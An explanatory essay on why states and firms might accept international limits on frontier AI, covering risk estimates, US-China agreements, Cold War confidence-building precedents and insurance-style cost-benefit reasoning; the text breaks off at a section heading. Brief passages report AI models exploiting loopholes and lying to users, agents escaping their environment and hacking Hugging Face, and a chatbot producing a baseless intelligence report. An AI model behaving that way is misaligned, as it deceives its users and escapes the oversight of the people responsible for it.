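# Why states and firms accept international limits on AI to prevent unlikely catastrophes

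## What are states and firms being asked to give up, and against what danger?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence will cause very large and possibly irreversible harm, up to human extinction. Since 2023, researchers, AI company employees and public figures have called for international limits on AI to reduce that risk. Most proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, and superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. The proposals range from having companies test models before releasing them to stopping the development of more capable systems everywhere, perhaps for decades.

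States and companies that accept limits on AI give something up immediately. A company postpones or forgoes revenue from its next model. A state may give up a military or economic lead and wait longer for new medicines and scientific results. In return, a disaster that might never have happened anyway becomes somewhat less likely. If it doesn't happen, nobody will be able to tell whether restraint was the reason. Whoever holds back also bears the loss alone, while everyone shares the benefit. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a collective-action problem, in which a developer that slows down to work on safety accepts a competitive disadvantage for the benefit of society at large.

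A state or firm that slows its AI development gives up more if its rivals keep going. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI research. Pacing, in their sense, means holding AI development to a speed that safety work can match, while racing means developing AI as fast as possible whatever the state of safety work. The signatories wrote that competition strongly discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. A US Treasury official quoted by Axios in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) said, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Even advocates of a halt accept much of this. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis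 and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

### Loss of control, misuse and war

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Scher and colleagues trace the danger to the way developers build these systems. An automated training process, rather than a programmer, determines a model's behaviour by setting hundreds of billions or even trillions of numerical weights. Engineers cannot tell with any certainty from the weights what goal a model has, nor can they set one by hand. Current models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, despite their developers' best efforts to prevent it. A far more capable system with the wrong goal might disempower humanity deliberately, for instance to stop people from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing something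 else. Scher and colleagues argue that developers are far from guaranteed to avoid creating such a system, though they do not try to prove that training will produce one.

A smaller loss of control has already happened. Axios reported that OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development. A warning event is a harmful incident like this one, which falls short of catastrophe but reveals a larger danger.

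A person or group can misuse a capable AI model to cause harm, such as by creating a new pathogen or launching a large cyberattack, without any failure of the AI. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, found that national security professionals worry about this most, with 72% of respondents placing adversarial misuse among their top three concerns. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, supported the survey. Of the 25 respondents who answered questions on chemical and biological weapons, 70% expected AI to add meaningfully to the risk of bioweapon development within three years.

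Fear of another state's AI could lead to war, because a government that expects a rival's systems to neutralise its nuclear deterrent has a reason to strike before those systems are ready. War could also begin by mistake. Among the nuclear and weapons specialists in the same survey, 62% ranked faulty or ambiguous AI recommendations among the top three risks to nuclear weapon systems, and the same share put the human tendency to trust a machine when time is short in their top three.

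A state or firm that is careful on its own gets little protection from these dangers. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calls uncontrolled superintelligence a public cost because it threatens the developer and the rival alike. A company that had stopped training a year earlier would suffer as much as the company whose system escaped. An engineered pathogen would also cross borders. The common interest in limits is weaker for war, because a state may hope to win one, or to build a lead so large that its rival dares not fight. Where a danger would harm the careful along with the reckless, each party gains a good deal if everyone holds back, but much less if it holds back alone.

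### How likely is a catastrophe?

No catastrophe on this scale has happened, so every estimate of its likelihood is a judgement, and the estimates concern different events. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) analyses answers that 1,321 AI researchers gave in 2023. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a poll of AI experts from May and June 2026. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an exercise with 22 people who disagreed about the danger. One side was made up of worried specialists, and the other was mainly "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which 272 experts gave estimates over three rounds and could revise them after reading each other's reasons.

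| Source | Outcome in question | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kauk, on AI researchers | Human extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2%; middle 90% of answers from 0% to 70% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts | AI causes the death of over 10% of people within five years | 2030 | Median 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if rapid |
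| Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts | The same | 2100 | Median 2% if slow, 10% if rapid |
| *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 0.12% among sceptics, 20% among the concerned |
| Institute for Security and Technology, security professionals | AI causes at least 10 million deaths | 2050 | 40% of respondents gave 5% or more |
| Saeri and colleagues, AI experts | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | 2030 | At least 10% for each of 18 out of 24 risks |

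The AI researchers' mean is three times their median because a minority gave very high answers. In the full 2023 survey, the share of respondents who saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the question's wording. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the survey's framing inflates the danger. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models. Their answers clustered around 10%, but Kauk thinks they probably repeat what people have written, so they add no independent evidence.

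For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers and asked them, in an open question, what worried them most about AI. In their own summary, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, they answer "our survey suggests not". This is compatible with a median of 5%, because a researcher can think extinction 5% likely and still worry more about harms that people suffer today. The team presents the replies as a record of concerns and does not claim that they have predictive power.

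Much of the disagreement is about how fast AI will advance. In the Forecasting Research Institute's slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks. The experts' median risk estimate for 2100 is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, and for 2030 it is more than twelve times as high. Some forecasters also doubted that a catastrophe would grow so large, because they expected warning events to lead to protective rules first. Low estimates that rest on this expectation are a poor argument for doing without limits.

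The 10% figures of Saeri and colleagues are higher than these, but they count much smaller disasters as catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a stricter definition, 800 million deaths in one case, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. They also caution that their own averages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The time horizon also matters. The hazard rate is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. If it stayed constant, a 10% risk by 2100 would mean about 0.14% a year, while 10% within five years would mean about 2.1% a year.

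Some people close to the technology dispute that the catastrophe is unlikely, so calling it low-probability already takes a side. In September 2026 a senior researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). That same month the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Klainerman (2026) reports two higher estimates in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% with no timeframe, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70% within three years, assuming neither regulation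 nor a coordinated slowdown. People who speak out are not a representative sample of their field.

In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, 61% of respondents thought the probability of an AI catastrophe was at or above the level they would accept to keep pursuing US leadership in AI.

### What the limits would restrict

Testing models before release requires the smallest sacrifice. A developer checks whether a model can help with something dangerous, such as a cyberattack or a weapon, and holds it back if it can. The results are hard to interpret. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of proposals since 2023, repeat the point that a model that fails at a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that answers biology questions well may not be able to help a novice make a weapon. Small changes to the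 prompt can also change the score. The British government's AI Security Institute has said that such tests cannot certify a system as safe.

Slowing training is a larger concession because it delays the capability itself as well as its sale. Parties could agree to slow down immediately or to wait for a trigger, which is an agreed observation or test result that brings a limit into force. With a trigger, they give up little until a sign of danger appears, but they depend on tests with the weaknesses just described.

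Limits on computation usually apply rules to models trained with more than a set amount of it, called a compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. Computation correlates with capability, and it is easier to count than ideas or data because it depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain. But the correlation is only an empirical regularity. As algorithms improve, developers get the same capability from less computation, so a fixed threshold becomes less effective unless the parties keep revising it.

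Verification, or checking that others are keeping to the rules, may require a state to give up some secrecy by disclosing where its AI chips are and letting outsiders see how they are used. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading AI chip of 2025, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 that year, so the rule would affect far more than the largest laboratories.

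A halt combines most of these measures. Scher and colleagues would prohibit large training runs and also ban some research, because better algorithms could otherwise undermine a cap on computation. People could go on using existing AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would forgo beneficial capabilities, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might expose sensitive information, industry and financial markets would suffer losses, and the arrangement would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing towards superintelligence is worse. Whether a reader agrees depends heavily on which estimate of the danger they accept.

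### How firmly a promise binds

Parties can make nearly any of these limits more or less binding. A treaty creates obligations under international law for the states that join it. Some treaties set precise limits at once, while a framework convention sets general duties and leaves the details to later agreements. A political pledge is a public statement of intent by governments without legal force, such as the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Governments can agree on a pledge faster than on a treaty and abandon it with fewer consequences. Scholefield and colleagues report that many researchers find existing international efforts insufficient, partly because so many rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

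A company writes its own commitments and can usually change them. Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, have published risk policies that refer to tests for dangerous capabilities. Voluntary restraint can have real effects, as when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model. Some expert respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute took that decision as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived and that governments would soon restrict a release, while others argued that voluntary restraint by industry takes the place of state action.

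A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline, that reduces misunderstanding without imposing limits. In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, 72% of the nuclear and weapons specialists wanted these measures for AI, such as sharing information about its role in nuclear command systems.

No world government can compel a powerful state to honour a treaty, so an agreement among such states has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it out of its own interest. This is difficult because of the commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but neither can be sure the other will keep it later. Each side most fears breakout, in which the other leaves or breaks the agreement and gains a decisive lead before anyone can respond. A hotline does not create this risk because it does not limit what either side can build. It may prevent a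 war that begins in error, but it would not stop either side from building a system that neither can control.

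## What have governments agreed to so far?

Governments have so far agreed mainly on principles and on ways to talk to each other. As of early December 2026, no agreement requires the United States or China to cap the training of AI models, test them before release, or let foreign inspectors into a data centre. These two countries make the most powerful models, so an agreement that leaves out either of them can do little about catastrophic AI risk.

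### Two declarations and a treaty

In November 2023 the British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration there. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident, and resolved to study the risks together and develop policies against them. The declaration is a political pledge that sets no limits or deadlines, so a government could keep to it without changing anything.

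A year later, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes the US account of that meeting and sees a resemblance to it in China's 2026 statements. The promise required little of either government, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine launch its missiles. It also leaves room for AI in everything that comes before the decision, so a president who personally ordered a strike because of an AI system's false warning would still have kept to the agreement.

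The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, drew up the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed it when it opened for signature in September 2024. China took no part in the negotiations. The treaty takes effect only once five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it, and it then binds only those that have ratified it.

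Parties to the convention must ensure that public authorities use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they may choose how to deal with private companies. Parties do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence. It also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. A state could therefore ratify the convention and still let a company train a model of any size.

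### Three meetings between Trump and Xi

President Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official dialogue on AI during Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 but did not formalise it, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Officials from both countries had met on AI in Geneva in May 2024 without reaching an agreement. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former US officials argued that safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. If they are right, a government can gain from such talks even when the other side concedes nothing.

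Calls for common safety standards grew more urgent in July, when a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face.

Another episode, from the spring, suggests how a line between the two governments might be used. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the talks, retells a CNN report that drew on four sources. During the US-Iran conflict, an American special operations analyst used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the matter. CNN published the story on 18 September, two days before US and Chinese officials met to discuss AI. Huxiu infers that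 the near miss led to the incident channel, but neither government has made that connection, and the timing is weak evidence for it.

At a meeting in New York on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. At the end of Xi's subsequent state visit to Washington, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" and a communication channel for incidents. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or "SI", to mean AI of every kind, which is much broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence.

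The September accord commits the two governments to exchange views again and to set up the channel. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. According to Huxiu, the governments had also not settled who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security, and China did not want one side to set the definition alone. Until they settle this, either government can stay silent about an incident and say it had no duty to report it.

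On 10 November, Bessent described a somewhat fuller programme in a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Shared testing methods could matter later, because an agreement with a trigger needs a test whose results both sides accept. But exchanging methods does not require anyone to run a test, disclose the result or hold back a model that fails.

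Trump and Xi met for the third time on 19 November, for about an hour, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent named an understanding on military AI as one of the trip's main achievements the next day. According to China's account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks. The wording of the September accord in the table comes from *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which sets the two official texts side by side.

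| Subject | US version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue (September) | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange (September) | "By" November 2026 | "In" November 2026 |
| Human control (November) | Humans involved in military decisions; no autonomous AI in major military actions | AI should always remain under human control; no mention of military use |
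| Incident channel (November) | Bessent, before the summit: a direct channel for serious incidents | No mention in the Shenzhen account |
| Testing of models (November) | Bessent, before the summit: an exchange of best practices | No mention in the Shenzhen account |

The disagreement over names has little practical effect. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese text kept to "AI". The difference over military use is more serious, because the only detailed account of that understanding came from Bessent, an American official, in a television interview, and he described it in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. The second version would permit an AI system to carry out smaller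 attacks by itself. Xi's formula is broader because it also covers civilian AI, but it does not specify what either country would have to do differently.

Neither account of Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen reports a new round of the AI dialogue, which both governments had promised for November. Xinhua reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relations. Trump and Xi also met President Vladimir Putin of Russia in Shenzhen, and the three announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026).

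### What confidence-building measures can do

Lonergan argues that the September accord is not arms control. The dialogue and the channel would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them, and they come with no verification or enforcement. She thinks it is more useful to judge them as confidence-building measures. She looks to the Cold War for evidence of what such measures can do, but warns that the politics and the technology are different now.

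The best-known Cold War measure is the hotline. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, so in 1963 the two governments set up a direct teletype link. President Lyndon Johnson used it during the Six-Day War of 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, he told Moscow that US aircraft were flying to the area only to investigate. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was entering the war.

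A US-Soviet agreement of 1971 is a closer precedent for the AI channel. Each side promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The two governments defined in advance which incidents required a message. Washington and Beijing have yet to do this for AI. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed on rules for warships and aircraft that met at sea, including a ban on mock attacks. Naval officers then met every year to review complaints, and dangerous encounters became less common.

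These measures did not limit the weapons themselves. The Soviet Union had about 4,000 nuclear warheads when the hotline opened and about 40,000 in 1986. Even with the hotline, the two sides could misread each other. In 1983 a NATO exercise called Able Archer alarmed some Soviet commanders enough that they put forces on alert, though historians disagree about how close this came to war.

In one case, confidence-building measures came shortly before limits on weapons. At Stockholm in 1986, 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed to announce large military exercises in advance and to accept inspections on their own territory. A year later, the two superpowers signed a treaty that eliminated their intermediate-range missiles and allowed much more intrusive inspections. The first agreement may have made the second easier. But Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985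 with a new policy towards the West, which could explain both agreements.

The record between the United States and China is less encouraging. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. In both cases the two governments had the technical means to talk, but the Chinese side did not use them during the crisis.

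AI adds a difficulty that the nuclear hotline did not have. Governments own nuclear weapons and usually know when something has gone wrong with one, but a private company may be the first to notice that an AI system has escaped its control. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, thinks private companies are missing from the proposed mechanism. A government can pass on only what its companies have told it, and the September accord does not require companies to report. Harjani thinks the channel is easy to achieve, but he doubts that the two sides will use it effectively and expects it to do little to reduce competition.

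### What each side wants and fears

Trump mainly wants the US to stay ahead in AI. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said in September. On the morning of his White House meeting with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice). He said China took the same position. Hours later, standing next to him, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts Trump's public rejection of new rules with his Treasury secretary's proposal of a formal channel with China.

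The two positions are more compatible than they seem, because an incident channel would let Washington learn of a danger without slowing any American laboratory. Bessent made a similar distinction after Shenzhen, when he said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. In the same interview, he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The administration also fears that Chinese companies are closing the gap by copying. In September, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of stealing the output of American models to train their own, a practice known as distillation. China called the accusation groundless.

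China wants access to advanced chips and objects to safety measures that could stop it from catching up. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports China's complaint that American export controls constrain Chinese companies. 中国经济网's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese economic press, welcomes joint work on risk assessment and global rules but says that technology and trade barriers raise the cost of innovation for everyone. According to Huxiu, Washington kept chips out of the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again, partly by targeting Chinese use of rented computing power in overseas data centres.

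A common limit on frontier AI would therefore disadvantage the two countries in different ways. If it froze capabilities at their present level, it would preserve the American lead, and Beijing could see it as disguised export control. If it slowed American companies while Chinese ones kept catching up, Washington would lose the advantage it relies on for security. A channel for communicating about incidents avoids this conflict because it doesn't change either country's relative position. That is probably why the two governments could agree on one so quickly, and also why the agreement is such weak evidence of how much further they would go.

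Lonergan finds that Washington and Beijing both worry about AI systems that influence decisions on nuclear weapons. In a 2021 position paper, China warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. China's leaders also see AI as a possible threat to Communist Party rule, a worry Washington does not share. Chinese support for "human control" may therefore include political control of what AI systems tell Chinese citizens, which would not improve safety elsewhere.

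### The United Nations and China's own forum

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise research on AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments discuss policy. Neither can impose rules. On 23 September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI told the Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security and asked governments to write shared rules. The Council can bind all member states, but the United States and China each hold a veto, and Trump had told the General Assembly a day earlier that his country rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. In July China launched its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which began with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. It attracts poorer countries more by offering access to AI than by promising to restrain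 it. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council against safety measures that become "instruments of denial of technology".

### Waiting for a crisis or starting small

The value of the September accord depends partly on what follows it. Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, argues that deeper cooperation must wait until inaction harms the United States and China too much. The history of the hotline fits this view, since Washington and Moscow set it up only after they had come close to nuclear war. The present caution of the United States and China fits it too. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), says that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in global competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

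Waiting is dangerous when a hazard may give only one warning, or none. The Cuban Missile Crisis frightened both governments without killing millions of people, and they had time afterwards to act on the lesson. A loss of control over AI might not leave governments that time. The Chatham House view could still be right as a forecast, in which case much depends on whether a warning event comes first and whether it frightens both governments or only one. The hack of Hugging Face and the near miss with the cargo ship, if either had any influence, led to a channel but no limits.

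Others expect more from small steps. In *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that a notification system requires only an admission that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust. He suggests that they name contact points, classify incidents and agree on emergency procedures. At the Security Council, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed going further. Countries would start with something all could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system.

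Small steps can also become a substitute for larger ones. Leaders can present a dialogue as progress on AI safety while their companies keep racing. The Soviet stockpile grew for more than two decades after the hotline opened. But an agreement on limits needs contacts, definitions and tests, and officials would have little time to develop them during a crisis. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. An agreed list of reportable incidents would be modest even by the standards of 1971, but it would give each government its first specific duty to the other on AI.

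## Why pay to prevent a disaster that will probably not happen?

Households insure their homes against fire even though most homes never burn down. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change calls an outcome "extremely unlikely" if its probability is 5% or less. *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* (Quiggin, 2018) notes that most of the risks people protect themselves against, such as car crashes, fall within that range. It attributes around half or more of the expected loss from climate change to outcomes this improbable. A low probability of AI catastrophe is therefore no reason in itself to ignore the danger. The decision depends on how much limits would lower that probability and what states and firms would give up by accepting them.

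### The break-even rule

Take a single decision-maker first, such as an imaginary world government that would pay for restraint and also suffer the disaster. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe without restraint, *q* the probability with it, *L* the loss from a catastrophe and *C* the cost of restraint. Restraint is worth its cost when

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*.

Restraint is worthwhile if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by at least its cost, *C*, divided by the loss from a catastrophe, *L*. If restraint costs 1% of a year's output and a catastrophe would cost 20 years' output, the cut must be at least 1 in 2,000 (0.01 ÷ 20 = 0.0005). The rule depends on the size of the cut, not the original probability. Restraint at this cost is justified against a risk of 1 in 1,000 if it would remove more than half of that risk, but not against a 10% risk that it cannot reduce.

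Restraint may also fail because others cheat or the limits miss the real source of danger. If it has only an even chance of working, it must cut the risk by twice as much when it does work, or 1 in 1,000. If failure would also let a more reckless developer take the lead and raise the risk by 1 in 2,000, then at the same odds, success would have to cut the risk by 3 in 2,000.

Twenty years' output is a low estimate of the loss from human extinction. It is the value of all future output if each year's output counts for 5% less than the previous year's. If each year's counts for only 1% less, the total is 100 years' worth, and lowering the probability of extinction by 1 in 10,000 would be enough to justify the cost. Neither total puts a separate value on the lives lost. The rule is also cautious because it treats the loss of everything as just a large sum of money. People who buy insurance usually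 pay more than their average loss, because a ruinous loss hurts them more than many small ones that add up to the same amount.

Even a sceptic's estimate of the risk might be high enough to justify a short period of restraint. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%. On the figures above, a year of restraint would have to remove about two-fifths of that risk permanently, but only a hundredth of the risk if the AI researchers' median of 5% is right. A halt that cost 1% of output every year for 20 years would have to reduce the risk by one percentage point, which is more than the sceptics' entire estimate and a fifth of the researchers' median. People who disagree about the danger could therefore agree on a brief or cheap limit and still disagree about a long halt. A delay is also worth much more if it gives safety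 researchers time to prevent the disaster than if it only postpones it.

### When the worst outcomes dominate the sum

The example assumed one loss of known size. Real disasters vary in size, so a decision-maker has to multiply each possible loss by its probability and add up the results. Suppose each step up in size doubles the loss. If each step also cuts the probability to a quarter of its previous value, it adds half as much to the total as the step before, and the total stays finite. If each step only halves the probability, every step adds the same amount, and the total grows without limit.

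The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman thought that climate change might resemble the second case. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he argued that observations of ordinary conditions reveal little about how often extreme ones occur, so nobody can measure the spread of possible outcomes precisely. Allowing for this uncertainty produces a "fat-tailed" distribution, in which probabilities fall more slowly than exponentially as outcomes get worse. Weitzman combined such a distribution with a standard assumption in economics, that each further loss hurts more as people get poorer, without any upper limit as their consumption approaches zero. His "dismal theorem" states that, under these assumptions, an extra unit of consumption in the worst future has infinite expected value, so a society should give up almost anything now to secure it.

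Weitzman used 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, plus a rough allowance for gases that warming releases, to estimate a 5% chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". To get a finite answer, he capped what society would pay to avoid the end of civilisation, much as regulators put a finite value on reducing the risk of one death. But the result depends heavily on the cap, and nobody knows how to set it. He concluded that policy towards such dangers is more like buying catastrophe insurance than like the usual weighing of present against future consumption.

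William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who built some of the first economic models of climate change, replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), a draft of *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011). He thought the theorem would justify spending unreasonable amounts to prevent very unlikely disasters. Suppose an asteroid might hit the Earth and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. On Weitzman's assumptions, the world should pay even if the probability of a collision were 1 in 10²⁰, or far smaller. Real societies accept a tiny chance of extinction when removing it would be ruinously expensive. If extinction is extremely bad but not infinitely bad, the infinite sum disappears.

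Nordhaus also showed that fat tails alone do not produce an infinite expected loss. The loss is infinite only if, as disasters get worse, their probability falls too slowly to offset the greater harm. This depends on the shape of the tail and on how strongly people dislike risk. He looked for such a tail in the economic records of 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output fell by more than half in about 1% of the ten-year periods he examined, mostly because of wars and commodity shocks. Even with declines this large, the expected loss would be infinite only if people were more averse to risk than they normally are. For the climate, he used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to argue that doubling carbon dioxide could not cause more than about 12°C of warming.

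Neither body of evidence helps much with AI. Superintelligence has no past record like the one ice cores provide for climate, and data on past national economies cannot include a disaster that ended all of them. Nordhaus himself listed "robotic enslavement", along with asteroids and financial meltdowns, among the possibilities that call for careful attention to extreme events. His objection to infinite losses still applies to AI. If any chance of extinction justified unlimited spending, it would justify racing to build AI as well as restraint, because people could always imagine a disaster that only more advanced AI would prevent.

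His other main point was that the dismal theorem does not imply any policy. The worst possible asteroid strike may account for most of the expected loss, but if nothing could stop it, it should not affect what anyone does. Likewise, under the break-even rule, the size of the danger matters only as far as restraint can reduce it.

The two economists disagreed less in practice than the theorem suggests. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), Weitzman argued that unlikely but very harmful events could hardly fail to influence the analysis, and said he was "far more committed" to his basic ideas than to the theorem. Nordhaus accepted that extreme outcomes can change the best policy a great deal without making the sum infinite. He compared this to building codes for earthquakes, where planners who consider ever rarer earthquakes may have to move houses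 further from a fault, but at some point the answer stops changing. The case for limits on AI does not depend on infinite losses, since a cut of 1 in 2,000 was enough in the example.

### Why people neglect disasters they have never seen

Even when prevention passes this test, voters and politicians may not demand it. *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) gives psychological and political reasons for this. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can think of examples, and there are none for a disaster that has never happened. Wiener calls this the unavailability heuristic. A second cause is mass numbing, in which people feel sympathy for a single identifiable victim but not proportionally more for millions. The third is underdeterrence, in which the prospect of punishment does too little to restrain the people who create the risk, because a large enough catastrophe might leave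 no court to punish them and no voters to remove them from office.

Wiener's title, *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, refers to the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource such as a fishery. In the lecture summary from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, he notes that societies can overcome that tragedy by learning from experience. Fishing communities, for example, can agree on quotas after they see their catches shrink. But nobody can learn from a disaster that destroys the society the first time it strikes. Wiener considers this the best argument for acting in advance. He finds uncertainty a weaker argument because people can safely learn about many uncertain dangers as they go.

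He expects experts to worry more than the public about dangers of this kind, although the public usually worries more than experts do about familiar risks such as plane crashes. AI only partly fits his account. Films have given the public vivid pictures of machines turning on people, and many AI researchers name other worries when asked an open question. Smaller accidents, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents, also give people some experience of the danger, which they lack with asteroids. But these accidents may also mislead, because a government that has seen several AI incidents end without deaths could conclude that the next one will too.

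Precaution against one rare risk can increase another. Wiener warns that some of these trade-offs could be catastrophic, and he does not recommend spending to prevent every imaginable disaster. The break-even calculation should therefore subtract any danger that restraint creates from the cut in probability.

### Paying as a group

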